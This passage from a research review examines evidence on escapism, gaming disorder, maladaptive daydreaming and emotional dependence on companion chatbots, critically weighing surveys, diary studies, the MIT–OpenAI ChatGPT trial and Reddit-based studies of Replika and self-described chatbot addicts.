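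The cutoff of 36 requires an average answer of 4, which makes it stricter than the DSM-5 rule. Everyone who reaches it must have answered 4 or 5 to at least five questions, because four 5s and five 3s add up to only 35. But a player who answers 5 to five questions and 1 to the rest scores 29 and counts as unaffected, despite reporting five criteria very often. Reaching the cutoff also doesn't guarantee impairment, because a player can answer "never" to the question about losing a job or relationship and still score up to 40 points on the other eight.

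In *Introjected regulation is the primary predictor of gaming disorder symptoms*, Strojny, Zajas and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to 930 Polish adolescents who had ever played video games, and 8.8 percent scored 36 or higher. The same adolescents took the Gaming Disorder Test, which has one question for each of WHO's three signs and one about the resulting problems. Players count as at risk only if they answer "often" or "very often" to all four.

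| Gaming Disorder Test question | Share answering "often" or "very often" |
|---|---|
| Difficulty controlling gaming | 25.5% |
| Increasing priority given to gaming | 27.7% |
| Continuing despite negative consequences | 25.1% |
| Significant problems in life because of gaming | 18.3% |
| All four | 10.8% |

An alert based only on trouble with control would have flagged 237 of these adolescents, more than twice as many as the 100 who met all four conditions.

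Most studies get lower estimates with the WHO criteria than with the DSM-5 ones, but here the WHO estimate was higher, so estimates depend on the wording of the questions and the cutoff as well as the definition. Both figures are well above the pooled estimates from earlier research, which are about 2 percent of people worldwide and 3 to 5 percent of adolescents. Nobody interviewed the Polish adolescents to check their answers, so some of those who met the cutoff may not have the disorder, as happened with the daydreaming cutoff in Israel.

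### Was the diagnosis premature?

In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, more than 30 researchers questioned WHO's decision. According to the Australian Computer Society's article *Gaming disorder now official*, the researchers agreed that gaming is a problem for some people but wanted to understand it better first. A critic quoted in Global Issues' *Gaming Disorder* (2018) said that nobody knew to what extent gaming disorder was a problem in its own right, or how it related to anxiety, depression and ADHD. People in the games industry asked how to distinguish a patient from a passionate player.

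WHO replied that gaming disorder is "a clinically recognisable and clinically significant syndrome", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO*. It based the decision on reviews of the evidence and a consensus of experts from different disciplines and regions. It said many countries already had treatment programs for people with these problems, and it expected a diagnosis to make health professionals more alert to the risk.

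WHO answers the worry about passionate players well by requiring significant impairment, but its answer to the question about depression is weaker. The existence of treatment programs shows that people want help, but a depressed person who games all day may want help too, and treating the gaming might not be the best way to help.

Surveys support the distinction between heavy play and gaming disorder. Kiszka, Strojny and Strojny (2024), in *High immersion/escapism motivation makes gaming disorder risk less dependent of playtime*, studied 294 people who played for at least 20 hours a week. Only five of them met all four conditions of the Gaming Disorder Test. Earlier studies, including *Intense video gaming is not essentially problematic*, had also found only weak or moderate links between hours played and symptoms. According to *Cross-sectional correlates and indirect associations linking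 parental warmth to scores*, functional impairment is concentrated in a group much smaller than that of heavy players.

### Questionnaires about motives

Reasons for playing might separate the two groups better than hours do. The Motives for Online Gaming Questionnaire has 27 items covering seven motives, and players rate how often each item applies, from "almost never" to "almost always". *Gaming motivations and gaming disorder symptoms* (Bäcklund, Elbe and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that compared these ratings with symptoms of disordered gaming. Each correlation in the table draws on more than 26,000 players.

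| Motive | What the player wants | Correlation with symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | To forget daily difficulties and withdraw from reality | 0.50 |
| Fantasy | To feel like someone else or be part of another world | 0.40 |
| Coping | To reduce tension and bad feelings | 0.40 |
| Competition | To enjoy challenges against other people | 0.31 |
| Social | To be with other people | 0.28 |
| Skill development | To improve concentration, coordination or other skills | 0.25 |
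| Recreation | To have fun | 0.15 |

The survey item "because it makes me forget real life" measures escape, and "because it helps me relieve stress" measures coping. These motives are easy to confuse in practice, and in a Turkish study the escape and coping items formed a single group.

Király, Billieux and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive model to understand and assess the motivational background*, built a longer questionnaire, the Gaming Motivation Inventory, because the existing ones each left out some motives or suited only certain kinds of game. They gathered 100 items from earlier research and gave them to 14,740 players, recruited mainly through a Hungarian gaming magazine. The final version has 88 items covering 26 motives, which fall into six groups: mastery, competition, stimulation, social, habit/boredom and immersion/escapism. The last group includes escape, coping, fantasy,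 identity (gaming is part of who the player is) and introjected regulation (playing to avoid feeling bad about oneself). "Immersion" in this label means a set of reasons for playing, and a player can be absorbed in a game without having any of them.

The Hungarian players played an average of 27.6 hours a week, nine in ten were male, and two-thirds were playing more than usual because of the COVID-19 lockdown. Escape and boredom may have meant something different to them than they would have outside lockdown.

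### What a correlation of 0.40 means

*The Associations Between Gaming Motivation and Internet Gaming Disorder* (Wang and Cheng, 2022) combined 49 reports with 52,254 participants and again found that escapism was the motive most closely linked to disorder, with a correlation of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.45). The correlation was only 0.22 for wanting to play a role, and 0.07 for wanting to explore the game world, which was indistinguishable from zero. If chatbots are similar, enjoying a character or an invented world is much weaker evidence of trouble than using a chatbot to get away from one's life.

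But a correlation of 0.40 is too low for picking out individuals. Squaring it gives 0.16, so differences in escapism account for about 16 percent of the variation in symptoms. The other 84 percent reflects other factors, including errors in the questionnaires.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 players have gaming disorder, close to the pooled worldwide estimate, and that escapism and symptoms both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.40 between them, about 12 of the 20 would be among the 250 most escapist players. That group's risk would be about 5 percent, compared with about 1 percent for everyone else. But a service that flagged the whole group would be wrong about 19 times out of 20, and would miss about 8 of the 20 players with the disorder.

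Part of the correlation may also arise because the measures of escapism and disorder overlap. Gaming to escape is one of the nine DSM-5 criteria, so a player who reports it scores higher on both. For this reason, Király and colleagues removed the item from their measure of symptoms. Among the Polish adolescents, escapism correlated with symptoms at 0.50 or more on the IGDS9-SF, which includes an item on escape, but not on the Gaming Disorder Test, which has no such item. The overlap can't explain all of the correlation, because Kiszka and colleagues also used the Gaming Disorder Test and still found correlations with the immersion/escapism motives of 0.30 in males and 0.40 in females.

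Almost every motive for playing is associated with more symptoms. This was true of 23 of 26 motives in the 2022 meta-analysis by Bäcklund and colleagues, and of all 26 among the Polish adolescents. Almulla, Alduais and Almulla (2026), in *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Motives for Online Gaming Questionnaire*, found the same for all seven motives among 303 Saudi players, with social motives showing some of the strongest associations, alongside fantasy and escape. People who care more about games probably agree more with every statement about why they play, and spend enough time on them for problems to arise.

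Introjected regulation may be more closely linked to disorder than escapism is. It correlated with symptoms at 0.68 in the 2022 meta-analysis, though only three studies had measured it. When Strojny and colleagues compared the strongest motives in their Polish sample, introjected regulation predicted symptoms best on both questionnaires. But one of its three items is about feeling a need to play for no specific reason, which is close to impaired control. Strojny and colleagues acknowledge that the motive could be a result or an early symptom of the disorder.

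In the Hungarian sample, boredom and habit predicted symptoms about as well as the immersion/escapism motives did (0.22 and 0.23 on a standardized scale). Players driven by boredom or habit include some who keep playing although they no longer see any point in it. Both groups of motives were stronger in players with more symptoms of depression, and Király and colleagues suggest that depression leads people into an apathetic, escapist kind of play. But they surveyed players only once, so their results fit equally well with the idea that compulsive gaming makes people depressed. Surveys repeated over months can better distinguish these explanations.

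Culture might also matter, but the evidence is weak. Wang and Cheng report that escapism correlated with disorder at 0.47 in individualistic countries and 0.25 in collectivistic ones. They suggest that closer supervision of young players and legal limits on play may protect escapist players in some Asian countries. However, their coefficient for this difference has the opposite sign from their description and is only 1.5 times its standard error, which is normally too small to be statistically significant. A survey of 358 Chinese students, *Medium-specific escape motivation in internet gaming disorder and problematic social media use*, found a correlation of 0.40, the same as the worldwide average. Students who escaped into games also tended to escape into short videos (a correlation of 0.75), so escapism may depend more on the person than on the medium.

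### Self-suppression and self-expansion

The psychologist Frode Stenseng and colleagues divide escapism into two forms. In self-suppression, a person uses an activity to shut out painful thoughts and feelings, often about themselves. In self-expansion, the person leaves everyday life behind to grow and have good experiences. The researchers' 14-item Escapism Scale scores the two separately. One self-suppression item reads "I try to suppress my problems", and another is about wanting to escape from oneself. The self-expansion items are about what the player gains.

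Stenseng, Falch-Madsen and Hygen tested the idea on 126 Norwegian players in 2021. Self-suppression was associated with more disorder symptoms, more negative feelings, greater vulnerability to depression, less self-control and lower life satisfaction. Self-expansion was associated with positive feelings and a sense of freedom, competence and connection in the game, but had no significant link with disorder.

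The results of Strojny and Strojny (2026), in *Post-gaming return to reality*, largely agree. They surveyed 259 Polish adults and then 193 Polish students.

| Correlation | Adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-suppression with disorder symptoms | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Self-expansion with disorder symptoms | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Self-suppression with self-expansion | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The 0.21 link between self-expansion and symptoms is probably not even a weak warning sign. Adults who scored high on self-expansion also tended to score high on self-suppression, and allowing for that overlap reduces the link to almost exactly zero. The overlap also means that players don't fall into two separate types, since the same person may play partly to forget a bad day and partly because the story is good.

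Stenseng's scale might distinguish Nadia from Paul better than a general question about escape, if Paul is mainly avoiding thoughts about himself and Nadia is mainly enjoying the plot. But self-suppression correlates with disorder about as strongly as general escapism does, so screening for it would produce a similar number of false alarms.

### The case for healthy escapism

Kosa and Uysal argue that escapism can be good for people and that earlier research focused too much on its harms. Drawing on a review of studies about how games benefit players, they describe four functions of what they call healthy escapism: regulating emotions, managing mood, coping with stress and recovering from effort. For example, a nurse who plays for an hour after a shift and then sleeps well is using a game for recovery.

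Their own data gave the idea little support. They expected escapist players to report more vitality, a sense of energy and aliveness, but found a weak negative correlation of −0.14. Strojny and Strojny reply that the survey measured only whether people wanted to escape, not whether playing had helped them recover. People who played to recover would therefore be recorded as having the same motive whether they finished refreshed or still exhausted.

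Király and colleagues also doubt that escapism is harmful in itself. They see it as a form of distraction, which can work well against strong emotions in the short term but leaves their cause untouched, so the feelings come back when the game ends. They expect little trouble for people who can switch between several ways of dealing with distress, and more for people who rely mainly on games. This is plausible and agrees with an older philosophical distinction between occasional escape and "entrenched" escapism, which is habitual and inflexible. But their survey didn't measure how many other ways of coping the players had.

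### Hours and escape motives among heavy players

Kiszka and colleagues wanted to know when long hours of gaming become a problem. They recruited 1,446 people through Polish gaming groups on Facebook in January 2022 and kept the 294 (202 male, 92 female) who reported playing at least 20 hours a week. They expected hours to matter most for players with strong immersion/escapism motives, as an earlier study of adolescents had found.

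Males showed the opposite pattern. The stronger their escapist motives, the less their risk depended on how long they played. On the Gaming Disorder Test, which runs from 4 to 20 points, ten more hours of play a week was associated with scores about 0.8 points higher for males with weak escapist motives and 0.5 points higher for those with moderate ones. For those with strong motives, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These players already had higher scores when they played few hours. At 20 hours a week, the fitted model puts them almost three points above players with weak motives.

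Among the female participants, hours played had no clear link with symptoms, while the motives had a moderate one. Kiszka and colleagues suggest that for women who play more than 20 hours a week, reasons for playing matter more than time does. With only 92 participants, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of time.

If the pattern holds for chatbots, ranking users by hours would work worst for those who use the chatbot to escape. The pattern needs confirmation first, though. The difference between the groups of male players only just reached statistical significance, and it contradicted both the researchers' prediction and the earlier study. The motive score also mixed escape with four other motives. Only five people in the sample met the criteria for suspected disorder, too few to show much about severe problems. The sample left out everyone who played less than 20 hours,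 so it can't show what happens as someone goes from light to heavy play.

The reported hours of play are also doubtful. One male player's answers added up to 7,000 minutes a week, or almost 17 hours a day. Records of play time would avoid this problem, but the study had only the players' own estimates.

### Leaving the game behind

Strojny and Strojny ask what happens when people stop playing, rather than why they play. They use the term "post-gaming return" for a smooth shift of attention and motivation from the game to other things. In their theory, a person plays to reach some goal, such as calming down. Once the person reaches that goal, it stops motivating them and they can turn to something else. If they are still upset but still believe that the game will help, they give less consideration to other ways of feeling better and find it harder to stop. A person who decides that the game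 isn't helping may also stop easily, so stopping easily doesn't prove that the game worked.

They measured this with eight statements about how players usually feel after a session. Five are about letting go of the game, such as "I easily forget about the game" and the reverse-scored "I want to get back to the game as soon as possible". The other three are about taking up other things, such as "I gladly switch to other activities".

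The first study surveyed an online panel of adults with an average age of 41, who played for about 8 hours a week. The second surveyed first-year students at one university, with an average age of 19, who played for nearly 10 hours a week. In both, people who found it easy to let go had far fewer disorder symptoms, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.61. Readiness to take up other things was less strongly correlated with fewer symptoms (−0.35 and −0.29), but it was also associated with more vitality.

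Self-suppression and the return scale together also predicted symptoms much better than self-suppression alone. Self-suppression accounted for 18 percent of the differences in symptoms among the adults, and adding the return scale raised this to 51 percent. Among the students, the figure rose from 21 to 36 percent. Self-expansion had almost no connection with return in either group, so players who escaped this way seemed to find it neither easier nor harder to stop.

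These effects are large for this field, but partly because the two questionnaires overlap. People who can't stop thinking about a game will score badly on the return scale and also report preoccupation on the IGDS9-SF. Two of the return scale's eight statements, about difficulty engaging in other activities and difficulty focusing on the world outside the game, overlapped most with the IGDS9-SF. Most of the results held when the researchers dropped those two statements. Even so, the scale may be measuring gaming disorder itself more than helping to explain why some escapist players develop it.

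The direction of cause is also unclear, since having few symptoms may make it easier to leave a game, rather than the reverse. Players described how they typically felt and were not surveyed right after a session, when their memory would have been fresh. All of them were Polish. Most played moderately and no clinician assessed any of them, so the scale's accuracy in people with serious problems is unknown.

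A chatbot service could apply the idea more easily than Stenseng's distinction, because it concerns what happens after every session. Paul might log off at three and lie awake thinking about the next scene, while Nadia logs off at eleven and forgets the story until the bus ride. The service could record when each returned, but it would have to ask them what they did and thought about in between.

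## Diaries, repeated surveys and experiments

Suppose Paul talks to a chatbot longest in the weeks when he is most miserable. The chatting may cause the misery, the misery may drive him to chat, or exams may cause both. Researchers can't tell which by surveying him once. Taking the chatbot away might help if the chatting is making him miserable, but otherwise he might lose his main comfort.

In a daily diary study, people answer the same questions every day for a week or two. Researchers can then compare each person's days of heavy chatbot use with the same person's lighter days, so lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, can't explain the result. The entries also show how people felt the day before and the day after heavy use. But an exam, or anything else that changes from day to day, could still cause both the heavy use and the low mood.

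Repeated surveys cover months or years. The usual analysis, a cross-lagged model, compares people who were equally distressed at the start and checks whether the more immersed ones are more distressed later. It also checks, in the same way, whether early distress predicts later immersion. This gives evidence about which comes first but doesn't prove cause, since chronic loneliness, for example, could raise immersion early and distress later.

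An experiment deals with such outside factors by assigning people to groups at random. If a coin toss decides whether each student gets a warm or a cold chatbot, the two groups should differ only in the chatbot, apart from chance. But researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream compulsively for a year, so the chatbot experiments so far have tested modest differences over short periods.

### Daydreaming from one day to the next

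In *Trapped in a Daydream*, Soffer-Dudek and Somer (2018) followed 77 people who considered themselves maladaptive daydreamers. Every evening for 14 days, participants rated how intense their daydreaming had been, estimated how many hours they had spent on it, and answered questions about their mood and symptoms. They averaged about four hours of daydreaming a day. The table shows how they felt on days of more intense daydreaming and on the days before and after.

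| | Same day | Day before | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dissociation | Higher | No clear difference* | Higher |
| Negative emotion | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Depression | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Social anxiety | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
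| Positive emotion | Lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

*Higher at first, but not after the researchers allowed for dissociation on the day itself.

The results for hours spent daydreaming were similar, except that social anxiety was not clearly higher on days with more hours.

Only obsessive-compulsive symptoms, such as checking, ordering and unwanted thoughts, consistently came both before and after heavier daydreaming. Soffer-Dudek and Somer describe this as a vicious cycle. Negative emotion followed heavier daydreaming but didn't precede it, which counts against the simplest account of escapism, that people fantasize more the day after a bad day. But the diary can't show the order of events within a day. If an argument at lunch set off an afternoon of daydreaming, both would appear in the same evening's report.

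Positive emotion was lower on days of heavy daydreaming. The researchers had expected these days to bring more pleasure as well as more distress, because many daydreamers say they enjoy the habit. The pleasure may have worn off by the evening, or people may daydream more on days that offer little else to enjoy.

The 2025 position paper cites this diary as evidence that daydreaming both follows distress and makes it worse. The diary better supports the claim that daydreaming worsens distress, because obsessive-compulsive symptoms were the only kind of distress that reliably came the day before daydreaming. That claim still needs some caution, because bouts of daydreaming that last several days could account for part of the next-day effect, and 27 of the 104 people who started the diary dropped out.

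### Daydreaming and sleep

Many people in online daydreaming communities say they lose sleep to their daydreams. Marcusson-Clavertz, West and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A daily diary study on maladaptive daydreaming, mind wandering, and sleep disturbances*, with 126 self-identified maladaptive daydreamers who kept a diary for up to eight days. The researchers preregistered the prediction that a day of heavier daydreaming would lead to worse sleep that night.

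People's sleep was no more disturbed after days when they daydreamed more than usual (the correlation was 0.00). A bad night wasn't followed by more daydreaming the next day either, though it was followed by more ordinary mind wandering. Yet people who daydreamed more on average also slept somewhat worse, with a correlation of 0.23. A survey that questioned everyone once would have found only this difference between people, and readers might have concluded that daydreaming harms sleep.

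The diary could easily have missed a case like Paul's, though. Participants could fill it in from six in the evening, so it could miss daydreaming late at night or in bed. The sleep questions covered restlessness, trouble falling asleep and overall quality, so someone who stays up until three with a story and then sleeps soundly until the alarm might report few problems. Daydreaming also varied much less within each person than between people, which left fewer unusually heavy days to study. The study is therefore evidence that a day's total daydreaming does little to predict that night's sleep, but it doesn't rule out harm from late sessions.

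### Distress a year later

Musetti, Soffer-Dudek and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal associations between maladaptive daydreaming and psychological distress*, surveyed 814 Italian adults in spring 2020 and again 13 months later. Among people who were equally distressed in 2020, those who scored higher on the MDS-16 had more stress, anxiety and depression in 2021. Distress in 2020 didn't predict more daydreaming in 2021. Daydreaming scores were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two surveys, compared with about 0.55 for the distress measures.

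The effect was small. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on daydreaming in 2020 scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on depression in 2021, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.15. The estimate for the effect of depression on later daydreaming was 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.13. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the data also fit a weak effect in both directions.

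Average daydreaming scores fell slightly over the 13 months while average distress rose, so daydreaming can't have been the main reason the group felt worse. Only 13 percent of those who answered the first survey completed the second. Most participants were probably ordinary daydreamers, since the average score of 31 was well below the corrected cutoff of 40. Musetti and colleagues point out that a 13-month gap between surveys may be too long to detect the effect of distress on daydreaming, which could happen within hours.

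Still, negative feelings tended to follow heavier daydreaming in both studies, over a day in the diary and over a year in the survey. This is some reason to think that daydreaming itself does harm and isn't only a symptom of unhappiness.

### Which gaming motives come first?

If playing to escape leads to gaming disorder, and doesn't just accompany it, escapist players should develop more symptoms over time.

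Starzec, Zajas and colleagues (2026), in *Gratification vs. compensation*, gave 120 pupils aged 14 to 18 at one secondary school the same questions twice, three months apart. They distinguished playing for gratification (the fantasy and identity motives) from playing to compensate for something unpleasant (coping, escape and introjected regulation). They expected gratification to come before symptoms and compensation to come after them, as in theories of addiction where people start for pleasure and continue for relief.

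The table gives standardized effects. Asterisks mark those that Starzec and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Motive | Effect of the motive on later symptoms | Effect of symptoms on the later motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 0.21* | 0.07 |
| Identity | 0.13* | −0.16* |
| Coping | −0.01 | 0.10* |
| Escape | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Introjected regulation | −0.05 | 0.08* |

Fantasy and identity motives predicted later symptoms, as expected, and escape did not. Escape still correlated with symptoms at 0.51 in both surveys, so a motive can accompany symptoms without predicting whether they will get worse. Pupils with more symptoms were later motivated more by coping and by internal pressure to play (introjected regulation), and less by seeing gaming as part of who they were.

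Most of these effects are doubtful, however. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, but the unstandardized estimate for identity was 0.18, with a standard error of 0.21. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 100 random groupings of the questionnaire items, the identity estimate ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, so even its direction depended on the grouping. The three effects of symptoms on later motives that were reported as significant also fall short of that threshold. Only the effect of fantasy on later symptoms comes close, with an estimate of 0.45 and a standard error of 0.23.

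The result for escape is also uncertain because the statistical model fitted the data poorly. None of the pupils reached the gaming disorder cutoff of 36 in either survey, and their average score was about 16 on a scale that starts at 9. The study measured small changes among teenagers who mostly have no problem, so it can't show what leads a keen player to develop a disorder.

The same research group had earlier surveyed young adults three times, also at three-month intervals, and found nearly the opposite. According to Starzec and colleagues, coping and escape were the main predictors of later risk, and gratification motives didn't predict it. They suggest that teenagers may differ because their brains' response to rewards is still changing. The difference could also be due to chance, since the teenagers were a small sample from a single school.

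If the difference is real, the same motive could be a warning sign at one age and not at another. A love of fantasy would also be a poor warning sign in chatbot role-play, because almost everyone who writes stories with a chatbot has it, including Nadia.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. One personal prompt was about what the person was most grateful for, and one impersonal prompt was about how historical events had shaped technology.

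The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being apart from it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

#### What chance decided

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Lower | Lower | Lower |
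| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Higher | Lower | Lower |

These differences were tiny. For loneliness they were a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4, and the largest, in emotional dependence, was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, which doesn't support the assumption that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

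Even these comparisons aren't purely random, because the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted, which the type of chatbot affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore partly compares text users who were keener than most with typical users of the engaging voice.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Participants on average became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people, but holidays or the season could explain both changes.

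#### What participants decided

Participants who chatted longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score. The advantages of voice over text also faded among people who chatted longer.

This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have become lonelier and also chatted more. The result is therefore the same kind of evidence as a repeated survey. It is weaker in one way, because the researchers measured chatting time over the same four weeks in which the loneliness developed, so it can't show which came first.

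Participants also spent far less time chatting than Paul does, averaging about five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, less than a sixth of Paul's daily time. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are already attached to a character.

Dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence at the end of the fourth week. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also became more dependent than others who started at the same level. Those who trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend were also more dependent, but the researchers asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so these feelings may have grown out of the dependence.

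### Replika users on Reddit

Four weeks is short for a relationship that may last years. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period using the Reddit posts of 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared each person's posts in the year before they first appeared in a Replika forum with those in the year after.

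The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI assistants. They matched the groups on earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of poor mental health, then used a method called difference-in-differences to check whether Replika users' language changed differently from the others'. They used software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch to classify whether a post expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

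Both kinds of post became more common among Replika users relative to all three groups. Signs of depression did too, in the difference-in-differences analysis. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with others.

Most of the gap in loneliness language between Replika users and the other three groups comes from a decline in the other groups. In the before-and-after differences that Yuan and colleagues report, such language hardly changed among Replika users (0.03) but fell in the other groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Suicidal language is more worrying because it rose among Replika users (by 0.12) while it fell in the other groups (by 0.10 to 0.19).

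The comparison works only if Replika users would otherwise have changed in the same way as the people they were matched with. That is doubtful, because people often turn to a companion chatbot when their lives are getting worse. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many of the 18 users interviewed had started when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Suppose a man's wife leaves him in March and he joins a Replika forum in April. His posts will probably be sadder over the next year than the year before, whatever effect Replika has on him. Matching him with someone who was equally cheerful until March doesn't remove that difference.

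The dates are uncertain too, because some people may have used Replika for months before their first post in a forum. The later posts may include those in the Replika forums themselves, where people often discuss loneliness. People who write about "my Replika" in public are probably more attached to it than most users.

Aalto University calls the study one of the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject, but adds that it does not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support helps or harms. The second description is more accurate, because although the results justify looking for worsening distress among companion users, they don't provide good evidence that the companion caused it.

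### Experiments with imagined chatbots

Two experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tested whether a more understanding chatbot makes people less interested in human company. Petrova (2026) describes them in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. The researchers had 167 university students read a scenario in which they talked to a chatbot. The chatbot answered with empathy and emoticons in one version and gave standard, robotic replies in the other.

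Students who read about the empathetic chatbot scored higher on psychological wellbeing, which covers mood, self-esteem and sense of purpose, but they scored lower on social wellbeing and were less motivated to meet people offline. Feeling close to the chatbot appeared to explain both effects. In the second experiment, with 350 students, the effects were stronger when they watched a video and imagined seeing the chatbot sitting in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world.

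These experiments test cause more directly than the Reddit study does, because the researchers chose which chatbot each student imagined. But the students reported how they felt about an imagined situation, not changes in their actual friendships, and people often predict their own behavior badly. Someone who expects to need friends less after talking to a kind chatbot may still see them as often as before.

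The MIT and OpenAI trial, which used real conversations, gives little support to the idea. People who used the engaging voice saw slightly more of others than people who used text, though that difference could be chance. The two results don't strictly conflict, since an expressive voice isn't the same as an empathetic character. But a month of real use is better evidence about behavior than an imagined conversation.

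### Early signs

Heavier compulsive daydreaming is the sign with the best evidence of coming before harm. It preceded distress in both the two-week diary study and the year-long survey, though the effect over a year was small and neither study involved chatbots. In the diary study, obsessive-compulsive symptoms preceded heavier daydreaming, but a chatbot service would rarely know whether a user has these symptoms.

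The evidence on motives for gaming is too inconsistent to use. Playing for fantasy preceded symptoms in teenagers, while playing to cope and to escape preceded them in young adults. No one has shown that either pattern applies to chatbots.

Among chatbot users, the most useful early sign of dependence is a mild form of it. People who felt some need for the chatbot after a week tended to feel it after a month, and earlier use of companion chatbots added to the risk. People who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, but the trial didn't establish that the longer use came first. If Paul felt uneasy without the chatbot in his first week, that would be better evidence of later dependence than his love of fantasy stories, which Nadia shares.

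## Users' accounts of dependence on chatbots, and the scales built from them

Nobody in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot nearly as much as Paul does. Such heavy users rarely take part in experiments, but some write about themselves on Reddit. Their posts describe how the habit began, what it displaced and what helped, in more detail than a questionnaire could. But these accounts may not be typical of heavy users, because they come only from people who chose to write, and researchers selected which posts to read.

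### How the UBC researchers collected their accounts

Shen and colleagues, most of them at the University of British Columbia, studied what people mean when they say they are addicted to a chatbot. They searched Google for Reddit discussions with words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and chose 14 forums about AI, addiction or life in general. Within each forum, software picked the 100 posts closest in meaning to a query such as "addiction". The lead researcher screened these by hand and added up to three of the most popular comments on each post. This gave 794 entries, written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025.

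Three coders with backgrounds in computer science then labeled the entries. In an early round their kappa was 0.69, and they disagreed mostly about people who discussed chatbot addiction without having it themselves. They decided to count only people who described their own addictive use, which raised kappa to 0.78 and left 334 entries. Agreement at that level means the coders read the posts in much the same way, though a clinician might have read them differently.

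Of the 334 entries, 197 described at least one symptom. The table gives the share of those 197 that mentioned each symptom, and the shares within the three types of dependence that the researchers later identified.

| Symptom | All (197) | Escapist role-play (83) | Pseudosocial companion (58) | Endless information-seeking (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | 66% | 47% | 4 people |
| Conflict | 32% | 34% | 33% | 6 people |
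| Trouble managing emotions | 24% | 17% | 36% | 2 people |
| Relapse | 23% | 23% | 22% | none |
| Withdrawal | 19% | 17% | 22% | 1 person |
| Mood modification | 14% | 13% | 19% | 2 people |
| Changes in thinking, such as brain fog | 12% | 12% | 10% | 3 people |
| Changes in personality | 3% | 4% | 5% | none |

One writer had five of these symptoms at once. They repeatedly deleted the app, felt excited by nothing else, and had chest pain when doing other things. Only chatting relieved the pain. Two people who were trying to cut down dreamed about using a chatbot, and one of them woke up believing they had broken a streak of days without chatbots.

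The percentages are lower when all 334 entries are counted. Conflict, the symptom closest to real harm, appears in 63 of them, or 19 percent. But nobody asked the other writers whether their work or friendships had suffered. Someone who writes two lines asking how to quit may have lost a job and not mentioned it. The share of self-described addicts who come to harm could therefore be much higher than 19 percent.

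The posts are even less useful for estimating how common dependence is among chatbot users in general. The search favored people who use words like "addiction", so it missed contented users like Nadia and people in trouble who don't see their use that way. Popular comments were more likely to be included. The researchers also left out posts by people who had since deleted their Reddit accounts, which may have removed some who quit everything online at once.

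Tolerance is missing from the table because Shen and colleagues didn't find it in its usual form, where a person needs more and more time for the same effect. More often, people broadened their use, opening several conversations at once or turning to the chatbot for more kinds of task and comfort. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broadening is a form of tolerance. That seems doubtful, because people also find new uses for tools they simply like, as when someone who asks a chatbot for recipes later asks it for help with a tax form.

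### Three types of dependence

The coders sorted 125 entries into escapist role-play, 86 into pseudosocial companionship (treating the chatbot as a friend, partner or relative) and 13 into endless information-seeking. They gave the remaining 110 no type. Many accounts mixed role-play with companionship, so the coders chose whichever dominated. For example, a person who was fond of a character but wrote mainly about long stories with a whole cast went into the role-play group.

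The typical courses below are pieced together from what people remembered, since the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

**Escapist role-play.** Paul would belong in this group. People here typically began with a character they already loved or had invented, and enjoyed exploring a world with it. They started more stories and began thinking about the next scene when they were offline. Then they lost interest in other things and their schoolwork suffered. One writer grew attached to a character in a television show, found chatbot versions of him and started several slow romances, which eventually took up all of the writer's time and attention. In 30 entries, writers were drawn by contact with admired characters or celebrities, and in 22 by escape from real life.

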